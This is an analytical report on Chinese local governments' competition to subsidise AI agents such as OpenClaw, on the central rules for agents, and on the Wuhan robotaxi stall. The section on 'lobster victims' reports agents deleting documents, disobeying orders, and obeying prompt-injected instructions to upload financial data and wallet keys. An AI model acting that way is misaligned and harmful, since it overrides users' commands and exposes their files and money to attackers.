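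None of the eight cases published in June, nor an earlier one from April, concerned AI or a digital project. In the April case, Zhaojue, a formerly poor county in Sichuan, budgeted 1.49 million yuan for three songs to attract tourists. AI or digital projects may appear among the roughly 2,000 cautionary cases that the centre and the provinces compiled. Xi warned against rushing into fashionable new industries and wasting money on them, so a mayor could take the campaign as a reason to be cautious about AI. But no publicly described case names anyone penalised for ignoring that warning.

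新华网 reports 60,965 cases in the first half of 2026 in which officials shirked their duties, did nothing, acted recklessly or only pretended to act, at the expense of development, public services or the environment. The figure does not separate officials who were too slow from those who were too rash, so it does not show whether they were under more pressure to act quickly or cautiously. A mayor deciding whether to delay an AI system for more testing could take it as a warning against either delay or haste.

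### What changed in the evaluations

The campaign did change some local procedures. Hebei created handover rules that required 12 outgoing city leaders and 211 outgoing county leaders to brief their successors on unfinished business and hidden risks. The briefings go into the officials' personnel records, which makes it harder to leave a faulty system behind without mentioning it. Huangshi, a city in Hubei, revised how auditors assess leaders, but neither change alters what earns a leader points during the year.

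As the campaign ended in August, Xi called for better "differentiated" evaluation, or judging places by targets that suit their conditions, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026). A week later, Tian Shuwei, a lecturer at the Central Party School, wrote a People's Daily commentary that still listed this as work to be done. *Qiushi*, the journal of the party's Central Committee, republished it on its website. Tian also wrote that officials had not entirely stopped building vanity projects, and that problems already corrected could return if the pressure eased.

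Differentiated evaluation could slow the race for AI or speed it up, depending on whether it changes the criteria or only the groups being compared. If a farming county no longer needs AI projects to score well, its leaders have less reason to buy systems they cannot supervise. But if a province sorts its cities into classes and keeps the same AI target for all of them, each mayor will face more evenly matched rivals. In the two-mayor contest, both mayors try hardest when they are evenly matched.

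## How are local governments speeding up the use of AI agents?

Local leaders have had a national target to meet since August 2025, when the central government issued plans to deepen the existing AI Plus initiative. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target "penetration rate" for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots and wearables.

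The document does not define penetration, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how to measure it. Penetration could mean the share of people who own such a device, the share of companies that use an agent, or something else. Since one figure covers both devices and agents, a city might approach 70% mainly because its residents replaced their phones.

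A central government plan for AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for 1,000 high-level industrial agents and 500 typical uses. The national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also prioritises "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines.

The State Council told local governments to consider local conditions and bring AI into government work in a safe, steady and orderly way. It also asked for better arrangements for tolerating failed experiments. It set numerical targets for penetration but none for safety.

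### Have local governments raised the targets?

Chongqing's AI target of more than 90% by 2030 is the same as the national one. This differs from growth targets, which cities usually set higher than their provinces do. A 90% target leaves little room to go higher, though a province could set an earlier deadline. Chongqing is only one of 31 provincial-level units, so its target doesn't show what the others are doing.

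Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, has stated a goal that goes further than the national target. In September 2026 it began offering each local company its own AI agent, which has information on the government's policies and helps the company deal with officials. In *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系*, 颜 (2026) quotes Huang Wei, chief data officer of the district's data company, as saying that Longgang would strive for every company to have one, though he gave no date.

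Cities have also set targets for one-person companies, in which a single founder uses AI agents to do the work of a team. Shenzhen wants more than 10 "communities" of such companies by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026). These are shared premises where founders get desks, computing power and help with paperwork. The number of communities nationwide rose from 95 to 618 in the first half of 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Hangzhou sees rise of AI-driven one-person companies* (2026). The 618 were spread over 75 cities, about eight per city, so Shenzhen's target now looks modest, though its communities must meet a minimum size.

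The evidence of escalation is clearer in the subsidies. Longgang used to pay up to 30% of a company's bill for computing power, with a limit of 6 million yuan. It later revised the policy, raising the share to 50% and the limit to 20 million yuan.

### Bureaus for promoting AI

Several local governments have created bureaus to promote AI. Longgang set up an AI and robotics bureau in 2025, the first in China according to Baptista's *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*. Wenzhou, in Zhejiang, opened a city AI bureau that September. Zhuhai, in Guangdong, and Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, followed in December (Xinhua, 2025).

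Wenzhou's AI bureau writes and carries out the city's AI plans and coordinates computing power, data and algorithms. Haizhu's tries to attract companies and find uses for their products in areas such as fashion design and connected cars. Qiu Weiming, of an AI industry association, told Xinhua that such bureaus would also help with safety, ethics and privacy, but none of the duties Xinhua describes involves inspecting or stopping an AI system. A bureau's technical staff could do that work, which few other local offices could, but the bureau would then be checking the projects it was set up to promote.

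### Ten days in March

OpenClaw, an AI agent released by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger in November 2025, gave local governments a popular product to support. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) explains that users connect OpenClaw to an AI model of their choice and to their email, calendar and other software. It then breaks a goal into smaller tasks, carries them out and remembers what it has done. Its logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users call setting up and training an agent "raising a lobster".

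One-person companies were a popular subject at the national legislature's annual session, which opened on 5 March 2026. The same week, the internet company Tencent held an event in Shenzhen to help people set up OpenClaw. Children and retirees came, as well as developers.

Longgang published a draft policy on 7 March offering subsidies for OpenClaw and one-person companies. The high-tech zone in Wuxi, the city that had backed Suntech, published its own draft on 9 March, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026). Changshu, a smaller city in the same province, announced 13 measures that evening, according to GMT8 Press' *Changshu plans to support "one-person companies" with up to 6 million yuan* (2026). Hefei's high-tech zone had also published a draft by then.

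On 10 March Longhua, another district of Shenzhen, offered up to 20 million yuan for key projects, twice Longgang's maximum (Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry*, 2026). Nanjing's Qixia and Jiangning districts followed on 11 March (GMT8 Press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy*, 2026). By 16 March, Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district and an AI community in Changzhou had also announced support (中国证券报, 2026). In total, at least nine places announced support within ten days.

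Central regulators issued warnings in the same weeks. By 9 March, when Baptista reported on the drafts, they had already raised concerns about OpenClaw's access to personal data. On 11 March Bloomberg reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on work devices. By 22 March the national cyber emergency centre and other bodies had published a safety guide, according to DoNews.

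The local governments were not necessarily defying these warnings, because their subsidies were mainly for private companies and entrepreneurs, while the reported warning about work devices was for the state sector. Some officials, however, wanted agents for their own offices. Futian, a third Shenzhen district, introduced a "Government Lobster" to take over tedious tasks from front-line staff. A project representative told Shenzhen Government Online that the agent ran inside the government's network and used existing cloud security.

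### What the money was for

The table shows the main terms of four drafts, based on the text published by 龙岗区政府, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, and on summaries by 新华网 and 中国证券报. All amounts are maximums.

| Draft | Sums offered | What applicants had to do | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, 7 March | 10 million yuan of investment | Found a promising one-person company | None for agents; the district removes identifying details from the public data it shares |
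| | 4 million yuan | Run a leading demonstration project | |
| | 2 million yuan a year | Buy or build OpenClaw agents (up to 40% of the cost) | |
| Wuxi high-tech zone, 9 March | 5 million yuan | Use OpenClaw to develop key technology for robots or automated inspection | Certified compatibility with Chinese technology; cloud platforms must restrict agents' access, block sensitive data and hold attack drills |
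| | 2 million yuan | Have a project chosen as a model (20% of purchases) | |
| | 1 million yuan | Offer free installation and development tools | |
| Changshu, 9 March | 6 million yuan | Win a place in a talent programme with a one-person company | Subsidies for a service that certifies the safety of add-ons |
| | 3 million yuan | Offer free installation and training | |
| | 1 million yuan a year | Put agents to work in manufacturing (up to 30% of the cost) | |
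| Hefei high-tech zone, by 9 March | 10 million yuan in computing vouchers, 2 million in model vouchers and 1 million in data vouchers | Develop projects based on OpenClaw or similar tools | None in 新华网's summary |

Under Longgang's draft, a company that spent 5 million yuan on agents could get 2 million back, even if the agents were untested. The district also planned to reward innovative and effective model projects, including projects in hospitals and government offices, but it did not ask applicants to show that their agents were safe.

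Wuxi published its draft only two days after Longgang, so speed alone does not explain the missing conditions. Wuxi would have required cloud platforms to give an agent only the access it needs for its task. This rule would limit the damage from an agent's mistake, though it wouldn't cover people who install OpenClaw on their own laptops. The certificate of compatibility with Chinese technology is meant to reduce supply-chain risks, not the risk of an agent deleting the wrong files.

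Changshu proposed to pay for safety certification based on the quality and volume of the provider's work. If volume counted for more than quality, the provider would have a reason to certify as many add-ons as possible, including unsafe ones.

In *China's OpenClaw push* (2026), Yuqi Cheng of the consultancy Sinolytics argues that the districts used to compete for companies and staff but now compete to have the most agents running and the most computing. The subsidies for buying agents support this view, but the same drafts also offered housing, cheap offices and investment to people who moved to the district, as local governments have long done to attract companies.

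### What became of the drafts

Longgang left the starting date blank in its draft. There is no public sign that it adopted a final version, and it is unclear how much, if anything, it paid people for using OpenClaw. It is also unclear whether Wuxi, Changshu and Hefei adopted their drafts unchanged.

Some local governments have finalized policies for one-person companies (OPCs). Guangdong issued a plan with 18 measures on 16 March (*18 measures to boost OPC!*, 2026). Lin-gang Special Area (2026), a development zone in Shanghai, announced measures on 25 March that offer up to three years of free office space. Hainan adopted a subsidy policy on 15 May that runs from 20 June until the end of 2028 (Global Trade Alert, *State aid to support the innovative development of AI OPC*). Because all three policies apply to a type of company rather than a particular product, they can outlast any one product's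 popularity.

Longgang carried out parts of its plan in another form. In June it offered 40 people a free week of training, including two days on running a one-person company. *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训 有意者可登录“技能广东”官网报名* (罗, 2026) reports that the trainees would build agents on Coze, a different platform. Those who then started a company in the district could get two months of free housing, as the March draft had proposed.

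In September Longgang offered companies 100 billion free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Huang estimated that a billion tokens cost about 10,000 yuan, so the whole offer was worth only about 1 million yuan. Each company could claim up to a billion tokens, so only 100 companies could receive the full amount. The district had by then paid out more than 10 million yuan in vouchers for factory robots. Those vouchers are the clearest record of its spending, but they were not for OpenClaw.

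The policy has since reached neighbourhood level. On 9 November the Daling neighbourhood in Longhua opened a service centre for one-person companies. 王 and 洪 (2026), in *大岭社区OPC服务中心揭牌*, link the centre to Shenzhen's plan for such companies. It helps people register a business, handle taxes and apply for subsidies, and offers shared desks. The services they describe do not include advice on using agents safely. Inland cities also support one-person companies. 王 (2026), in *China's One-Person Economy*, reports that founders in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, can get three years of free rent.

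### "Lobster victims" and the end of the craze

Some users soon regretted installing OpenClaw. CFR's *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* describes users who called themselves "lobster victims" after their agents deleted documents or disobeyed orders. Gordon reports that attackers elsewhere tricked agents into uploading financial information and cryptocurrency wallet keys. They used "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions for the agent in a web page or other material it reads. Engineers in China were charging 500 yuan to install OpenClaw and also offered to remove it for a fee.

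These reports show that the harms were real, but nobody has published a count of incidents, so it is unclear how common they were. None of the victims' accounts mentions a local subsidy. Many people had installed OpenClaw themselves or with help from a company, so they might have lost their files even if Longgang had never published its draft.

The security company SecurityScorecard counted about 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China in mid-March, compared with 48,900 in the United States. By September the United States had more, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026), which attributes the decline in enthusiasm mainly to the difficulty of using the software and the cost of tokens. An agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot uses in a conversation. Local governments had offered free installation and computing power, but this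 was evidently not enough to sustain the enthusiasm.

### What companies do with agents

Businesses kept adopting agents as the OpenClaw craze faded. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) cites a survey by the Chinese research organisation Shaqiu, which found that 40.3% of companies were using agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024. We can't use this figure to judge how close China is to its 70% target, because the target also covers devices and may not count companies at all. The survey also counts a company that tried one agent in its marketing department the same as one that relies on agents every day.

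Xinhua gives examples of serious use, including a factory in Nanjing where the telecommunications company ZTE has more than 80 agents. Some of them decide which box should go to which production line and when. At night, one agent uses the next day's orders to move materials closer to where workers will need them. ZTE says this has cut the distance travelled to collect materials from more than 400 kilometres a month to about 160.

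At Mengniu, a dairy company, an employee who could not program built an agent that helps diagnose sick cattle. Farm workers enter symptoms such as a fever or a fall in milk production, and the agent asks further questions and suggests what may be wrong. The company says that assessing a case now takes two hours instead of about a day and a half. It gives no figure for how often the diagnoses are right.

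Zhang Qianchao, an entrepreneur in Hangzhou, also has about 80 agents, but he has no employees. The agents follow trends on foreign social media, design baseball caps and answer customers. His company and ZTE's factory would score the same if only the number of agents counted, even though a mistake could do more damage at the factory, where it could stop production.

Many companies have yet to profit from agents. In an international survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 88% of organisations were building agents into their systems, but only 24% reported a return on their investment from several uses of AI. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told Xinhua that agents are still too unreliable for long tasks, which keeps companies from using them in their main operations. He also named data leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as obstacles. Some companies are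 therefore cautious without pressure from local officials, because they would bear much of any loss.

### Are officials doing this for promotion?

In Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*, an anonymous official said that many of the policies were simply following a trend. Her eastern province had little basis for an AI industry, but her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was preparing its own OpenClaw policy. She said officials had to talk about AI constantly, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". The year before, her government had pushed hard for DeepSeek, but staff now mostly used another company's model.

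Longgang has a written policy linking officials' careers to new technology. Since 2024 the district has used public construction and computer projects to try out new products, and 新华网 reports that officials' record of innovation in this scheme is an "important reference" when the district decides whom to appoint. The district's technology bureau, discipline commission and audit bureau have also listed matters for which officials can escape blame if an experiment fails. The scheme is much broader than AI agents. It includes optical networks and classroom microphones, and 131 of its projects involve AI. The district does not say whether anyone has won a promotion through the scheme.

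The timing and location of the March drafts also fit a contest for promotion. Five of the nine places are in Jiangsu and two are in Shenzhen, so most had a competitor under the same provincial or city leadership. Longhua doubled Longgang's highest offer within three days. The policies were also very similar, as we would expect from Luo and colleagues' findings once Beijing has endorsed a technology. The party had launched its campaign against vanity projects only weeks before the race began, but this evidently did not deter these leaders.

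But neighbouring cities also compete for companies, and Jiangsu and Shenzhen have many companies that could use agents. District leaders in Beijing and Shanghai presumably want promotion too, yet Cheng found no subsidies specifically for OpenClaw in either city by 25 March. Shanghai supported it with a developer competition instead.

Local governments may also want to reduce unemployment. It was a widespread worry when Hefei announced its support for one-person companies, and Daling's centre combines business advice with help in finding work. A free desk and some computing power may help a graduate who cannot find a job. But each of these companies employs only one person, and Zhang had planned to hire a team before he decided to use agents, according to Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026). Such companies are also unlikely to bring in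 much tax at first. Local governments may hope that a few will grow large, and Longgang's offer of investment would give it a share of the profits if they did.

AI companies had financial reasons to encourage the craze. OpenClaw is free, but it uses tokens, which Chinese companies sell. Moonshot AI, which had launched its own version of OpenClaw, held an event with the Longgang government on 14 March where its engineers installed the software for free. Wuxi and Changshu offered to pay platforms for providing such installations. Nvidia makes chips that run AI models, and its chief executive had called OpenClaw the "single most important release of software probably ever", as Zhang reports in *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. The companies stood to gain from the subsidies, but there is no public evidence that they lobbied for them.

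Much of the demand came from the public. Nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters one Friday in March to have OpenClaw installed, and the online marketplace Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales that month. People were already excited about OpenClaw when Longgang published its draft, so the subsidies cannot have started the craze. Companies' use of agents had also been growing since at least the end of 2024, well before the March drafts.

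The hope of promotion probably had more effect on how quickly local governments announced support for agents than on how many people kept using them. A district can publish a draft policy in days and give away a million yuan's worth of tokens without straining its budget, but it can't make an unreliable agent worth paying for. Government offices may be different, because officials there can order staff to use an agent even if it saves no time.

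No study has yet isolated the effect of promotion incentives on the use of AI agents. Researchers could compare party secretaries just below the age limit for promotion with those just above it, as He and colleagues did for water pollution, to see whether the younger group published their drafts sooner or offered more money. The nine places that acted in March are too few for such a comparison, but the 75 cities with communities for one-person companies might be enough.

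## What do the central rules on AI require, and have they been enforced?

Two months after local governments raced to subsidise OpenClaw, the central government published its first policy document on AI agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the Agent Opinions on 8 May 2026 with the planning commission and the industry ministry. Of the document's 38 points, 19 list uses for agents, from scheduling factory work to reviewing evidence for courts, and ten deal with safety. An official said in the agency's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that the document helps carry out AI Plus and its 70% target.

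The Agent Opinions may speed up deployment as well as make it safer, because a mayor who wants to install agents early can now cite guidance from three central regulators. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026), said the Opinions give government bodies, state-owned companies and technology platforms a policy basis for running pilots.

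### Which decisions may an agent make?

The regulators want clear boundaries between decisions only the user can make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent can make by itself, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it, and the agent may not go beyond what they have authorised. An agent that books train tickets, for example, might compare departures by itself, ask before paying, and let the traveller decide whether to go.

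The regulators did not assign specific decisions to these classes. Geopolitechs lists some that developers will have to classify, including making payments, deleting files, approving loans and controlling industrial equipment. Authorisation can also be vague. Meng points out in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* that users may simply grant an agent access to their computer, which lets it read documents and security keys they never meant to share. In a benefits office, the user with the final say is presumably the clerk, not the resident whose payment the agent stops.

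The regulators want developers to build in rules and limits to control agents' behaviour. They also want records that make an agent's actions traceable, but they propose only to "explore" this, perhaps using blockchain, and only for important uses. The text does not specify how long anyone must keep such records or who may read them.

How closely the authorities supervise an AI agent depends on where it is used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator decide which uses to allow and are to apply measures such as filing (registering the agent with a regulator), testing, and recalling faulty products. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, companies assess their own products, report information, and follow the rules of platforms and industry bodies.

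The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. The regulators support mandatory standards for health care, transport, the media and public security, so they probably count at least these as sensitive. It is less clear whether government work counts. Geopolitechs expects strict rules for an agent that approves applications, but a city that wants to deploy one quickly could describe it as office software.

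The three regulators also plan indicators for evaluating the development of agents. The text does not specify whether these will count failures as well as installations, which will matter a great deal if the indicators are added to local scorecards.

### Which duties are binding?

The Agent Opinions are policy, not law, and set no start date or fines. The closest thing to a penalty is a voluntary credit-rating scheme, in which concealing defects or abusing the technology would count against a company. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the Opinions "guidelines", and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as groundwork for later rules. Officials still have reason to follow central policy, but regulators could fine a company that ignored the Opinions only if it had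 also broken another rule.

Some secondary accounts say that the Agent Opinions became enforceable in July 2026. The text, the official Q&A and Xinhua's announcement give no such date, and the mistake probably comes from two other documents. On 1 July a national standards committee issued a security guide for organisations that use agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*). The law firm Morrison Foerster classes the guide as practical guidance, not binding regulation. Separate measures on human-like AI, which five government bodies had released in April, took effect on 15 July (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups AI ethics, agents and human-like AI together as developments of July 2026, which makes the dates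 easy to confuse.

| Document | Audience | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on large models in government, October 2025 | Government departments | Reference |
| OpenClaw security guidance, March 2026 | OpenClaw users | Advice |
| Agent Opinions, May 2026 | Regulators, developers and users | Policy, with no fines |
| Security guide for agents, July 2026 | Organisations that use agents | Guidance |
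| Measures on human-like AI, in force from July 2026 | Public services that offer sustained emotional interaction | Binding |
| Rules on generative AI and algorithms | Companies that offer such services to the public | Binding, with fines of up to 100,000 yuan, shutdown orders and loss of the business licence |
| Cybersecurity, data and privacy laws | Organisations that run networks or handle personal data | Binding, with security incidents reportable within four hours |

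The last two rows contain most of the binding duties that apply to agents, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. A company that offers an agent to customers will probably have to file its algorithm and its AI service with regulators. The maximum fine for not filing is 100,000 yuan, a twentieth of what Longgang's draft offered companies each year for buying agents, though a shutdown order would do the company much more harm.

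These filing duties do not generally apply to an organisation that uses an agent only among its own staff. Privacy law still applies, so the organisation needs a lawful reason to process personal data and has to protect that data. It must also report security incidents to regulators within four hours of detecting them, and sooner if they affect critical infrastructure. But an office whose agent wrongly refuses someone's benefits may have no duty to report the error, because it is not necessarily a security incident.

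China has no general AI law to fill these gaps. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In 2025, legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but does not give companies detailed duties.

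Most of what has followed the Agent Opinions is voluntary. In July internet companies signed a self-regulatory pact on protecting personal information in agents (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). In September the government issued a new version of its AI safety framework, which sets out principles (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). A second industry pact followed in November, with 20 founding members including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. Its eight commitments include improving security and deploying agents faster in manufacturing and commerce (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026)).

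Companies have reacted more sharply to a binding rule. Shortly before the measures on human-like AI took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off the customised agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). Most of these were probably characters to talk to, not agents that could act on a user's accounts. The rule may not have been the only reason. ByteDance called the change to Doubao a product adjustment, and an analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought that the features also made too little money. Still, both companies chose 15 July for the shutdown, the day the measures took effect.

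### Warnings about OpenClaw and advice for government offices

Regulators responded to OpenClaw within days of the first subsidy drafts. On 11 March 2026 a vulnerability database affiliated with the industry ministry published advice on reducing OpenClaw's security risks, according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*. In its warnings, the ministry recommended limiting agents' exposure to the internet, granting them as few permissions as possible, checking their logs and installing security fixes. Reed Smith reports that researchers and companies disclosed nearly 100 vulnerabilities in major agents in the first three months of 2026. Some of these let an attacker take over an agent if its user visited a malicious web page.

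Only news reports describe the stronger warning to state bodies about work devices, so it is unclear whether it amounted to a ban or whether anyone checked that offices complied.

At the same time, other parts of the state were encouraging people to use OpenClaw. The National Supercomputing Internet Platform, a state-backed computing service, offered each user 10 million free tokens over two weeks, worth about 100 yuan at the price Longgang's data company later quoted. China Policy concludes that the central authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments while worrying about cybersecurity, and a district leader could reasonably have thought the same.

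On 10 October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning commission published general guidance for government offices, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The guidelines encourage central and local offices to use large models to answer enquiries, speed up paperwork, conduct surveillance and predict natural disasters. According to CSET's summary, they also warn against adopting models indiscriminately and urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as their superiors.

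Sharing systems could save money, but a fault in one system could then affect many offices at once. The regulators call the guidelines only a "basic reference", and the guidelines do not explain how an office should choose a model. The regulators wrote them a month before OpenClaw appeared, mainly for systems that answer questions and assist staff, so they are less helpful to an office that lets an agent change records by itself.

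### What local documents kept

We do not know whether any province or city has issued its own version of the Agent Opinions, so we cannot yet tell how local governments will treat the three classes of decision or the requirement for traceable behaviour. Local documents on AI Plus and OpenClaw allow only a partial comparison.

Local governments kept using numerical targets. On 30 December 2025, Chongqing's economy and information technology commission issued a plan for applying AI Plus to manufacturing. The plan calls for 90% of larger companies to use digital design tools by 2027, and for the city to have 30 "industry brains", 40 "future factories" and 40 top-ranked smart factories by then. None of its main objectives is a measure of safety. Chongqing copied this imbalance from the State Council, which had not set a numerical target for safety either.

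Safety conditions varied more. Wuxi proposed limits on agents' access two days before the national advice on OpenClaw was issued. Longgang's draft came even earlier and had no such limits. The district could not have been ignoring advice that had not yet been issued, though it could have added limits to a final version.

The advice to share systems seems to have had a weaker effect. Futian introduced its own government agent about five months after the October guidelines. The agent may use a model shared across Shenzhen, in which case the district followed the advice at least in part. Longgang's list of excusable failures already met the State Council's request to tolerate failed experiments.

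### How cities competed for robotaxis

Self-driving taxis face firmer rules than most software agents because companies need permits to run them on public roads. Cities have still competed to host them. iChongqing's *China's Robotaxi Sector Advances Commercialization as Key Players Hit New Milestones* (2026) counted 26 cities officially involved by early April 2026.

Shanghai issued its first eight permits for demonstration services at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The recipients included local taxi companies, an arm of the city's carmaker SAIC, and companies from outside the city such as Baidu (Wang and Yu, 2025, *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services*). Shenzhen had already passed China's first local law on self-driving vehicles. Wuhan hosted the largest fully driverless operation of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, with more than 1,000 cars by late 2024 and an operating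 area of about 3,000 square kilometres.

A mayor can easily show a robotaxi fleet to superiors as an achievement, but nobody has tested whether hosting one helps a mayor's career. Cities also want the investment and the technology companies. But a fleet threatens taxi drivers' jobs, which led Wuhan residents to protest in 2024. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, regulators then stopped approving new robotaxis for several months to calm the public, so concern about jobs slowed deployment before the failure in Wuhan did.

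### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in the middle of Wuhan's roads. The first reports came at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars had stopped, while 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) puts the number at 80 to 100. Some blocked major ring roads, and other drivers ran into the back of them. Police reported no injuries.

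One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his robotaxi stopped. A journey that normally took 20 minutes lasted nearly two hours. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, he said that customer service did not answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car blamed a "network issue". He could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Apollo Go offered him two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

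One passenger reported using the emergency button to reach an operator within seconds and then walking away. Another reported that the system cut off every call and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts. Even if all the cars had stopped for the same reason, the company had apparently not prepared to help passengers in a hundred cars at once.

The robotaxis stopped taking passengers in Wuhan the next day. In April three agencies, including the industry ministry, called a meeting with officials from cities with robotaxis or self-driving pilots and told the cities to review their own operations fully and improve safety monitoring. On 29 April Bloomberg reported that the authorities had also stopped issuing new permits for vehicles that need no human driver, and that companies could not add cars, begin new test projects or expand to new cities. The report relied on people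 who were not authorised to speak, and the ministries did not respond to requests for comment.

Companies already operating elsewhere could continue. Pony.ai and WeRide, two of Baidu's competitors, added hundreds of cars between the start of the year and late May, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). They may have added many of these cars before the freeze or under permits they already held, so the expansion does not show that they violated the freeze.

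Cities remained interested in robotaxis during the freeze. On 25 May Shenzhen revised its law to open the way for driverless taxis across the city from 1 July (Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis*, 2026). The national review ended in late June, and by 24 July some cities had begun to issue permits again (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). Momenta, another self-driving company, received one of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*).

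Service in Wuhan took a little longer to resume. By 3 August passengers could again order an Apollo Go car in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The cars ran mainly on simpler suburban roads and avoided the crowded centre. Some users in Caidian, one of those districts, could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

### What the public learned about the cause

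Within hours, the police announced a suspected "system failure", a term too broad to identify the cause. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that the city would publish the findings of its investigation and the company's corrections. Five months later, Apollo Go had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The city does not appear to have published its findings either.

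The cars most likely lost contact with Baidu's computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this would be a better explanation than a fault in the driving software for so many cars stopping together. 凤凰网 reports the same cause and says the cars then followed a "minimum risk strategy" by stopping where they were. Stopping can be the safest choice when one car has trouble on a quiet street, but on a fast ring road it puts passengers and other drivers at risk. Zhu thought the cars should have been able to pull over.

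Competition between cities may not have caused the fault. In December 2025, robotaxis run by Google's sister company Waymo also stopped in San Francisco after a power cut disabled the traffic lights. But Wuhan had allowed a very large fleet to rely on one company's system, so a single failure could block roads across the city. Without the findings, we do not know whether officials had asked Baidu what its cars would do if they lost their connection.

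A new mandatory national standard on the safety of self-driving systems would require the car's own system to be able to respond reasonably without outside help if communications become unstable or remote help fails. The drafters finished the version for final approval on 16 June, but it is unclear whether the authorities have since approved it or when it would take effect. In August the authorities also proposed road safety legislation with duties for self-driving vehicles and their makers, according to OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

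### Why regulators could act quickly

The authorities imposed a national freeze about a month after the breakdown in Wuhan, while Haining took five months to stop its polluting solar factory. Three features of the Wuhan case probably explain much of the difference.

Nobody could hide the Wuhan failure, because the cars blocked major roads, passengers posted videos, and police had to rescue people. That visibility may have mattered more to regulators than injuries did. In December 2025, a robotaxi seriously injured two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan. OECD's *Robotaxi Accident in Zhuzhou Injures Two Pedestrians, Sparks Regulatory Concerns* (2025) records that the operator suspended its service, but no national freeze followed. Police said the Wuhan stall injured nobody, but a hundred cars failing at once suggested a danger to every city with a fleet. The Zhuzhou crash may also have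 made regulators more willing to act in April.

Because new robotaxis needed permits, the authorities could also stop approving them without proving that Baidu had broken a law or calculating a fine. This worried investors immediately, and Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% on the day of Bloomberg's report. A city would have struggled to ignore the freeze in secret, since anyone can see a new robotaxi on the road.

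Finally, Baidu was clearly responsible for the problem. It had developed the driving system, ran the service and controlled the computers the cars depended on, so neither the city nor another company could plausibly be the main target of an investigation.

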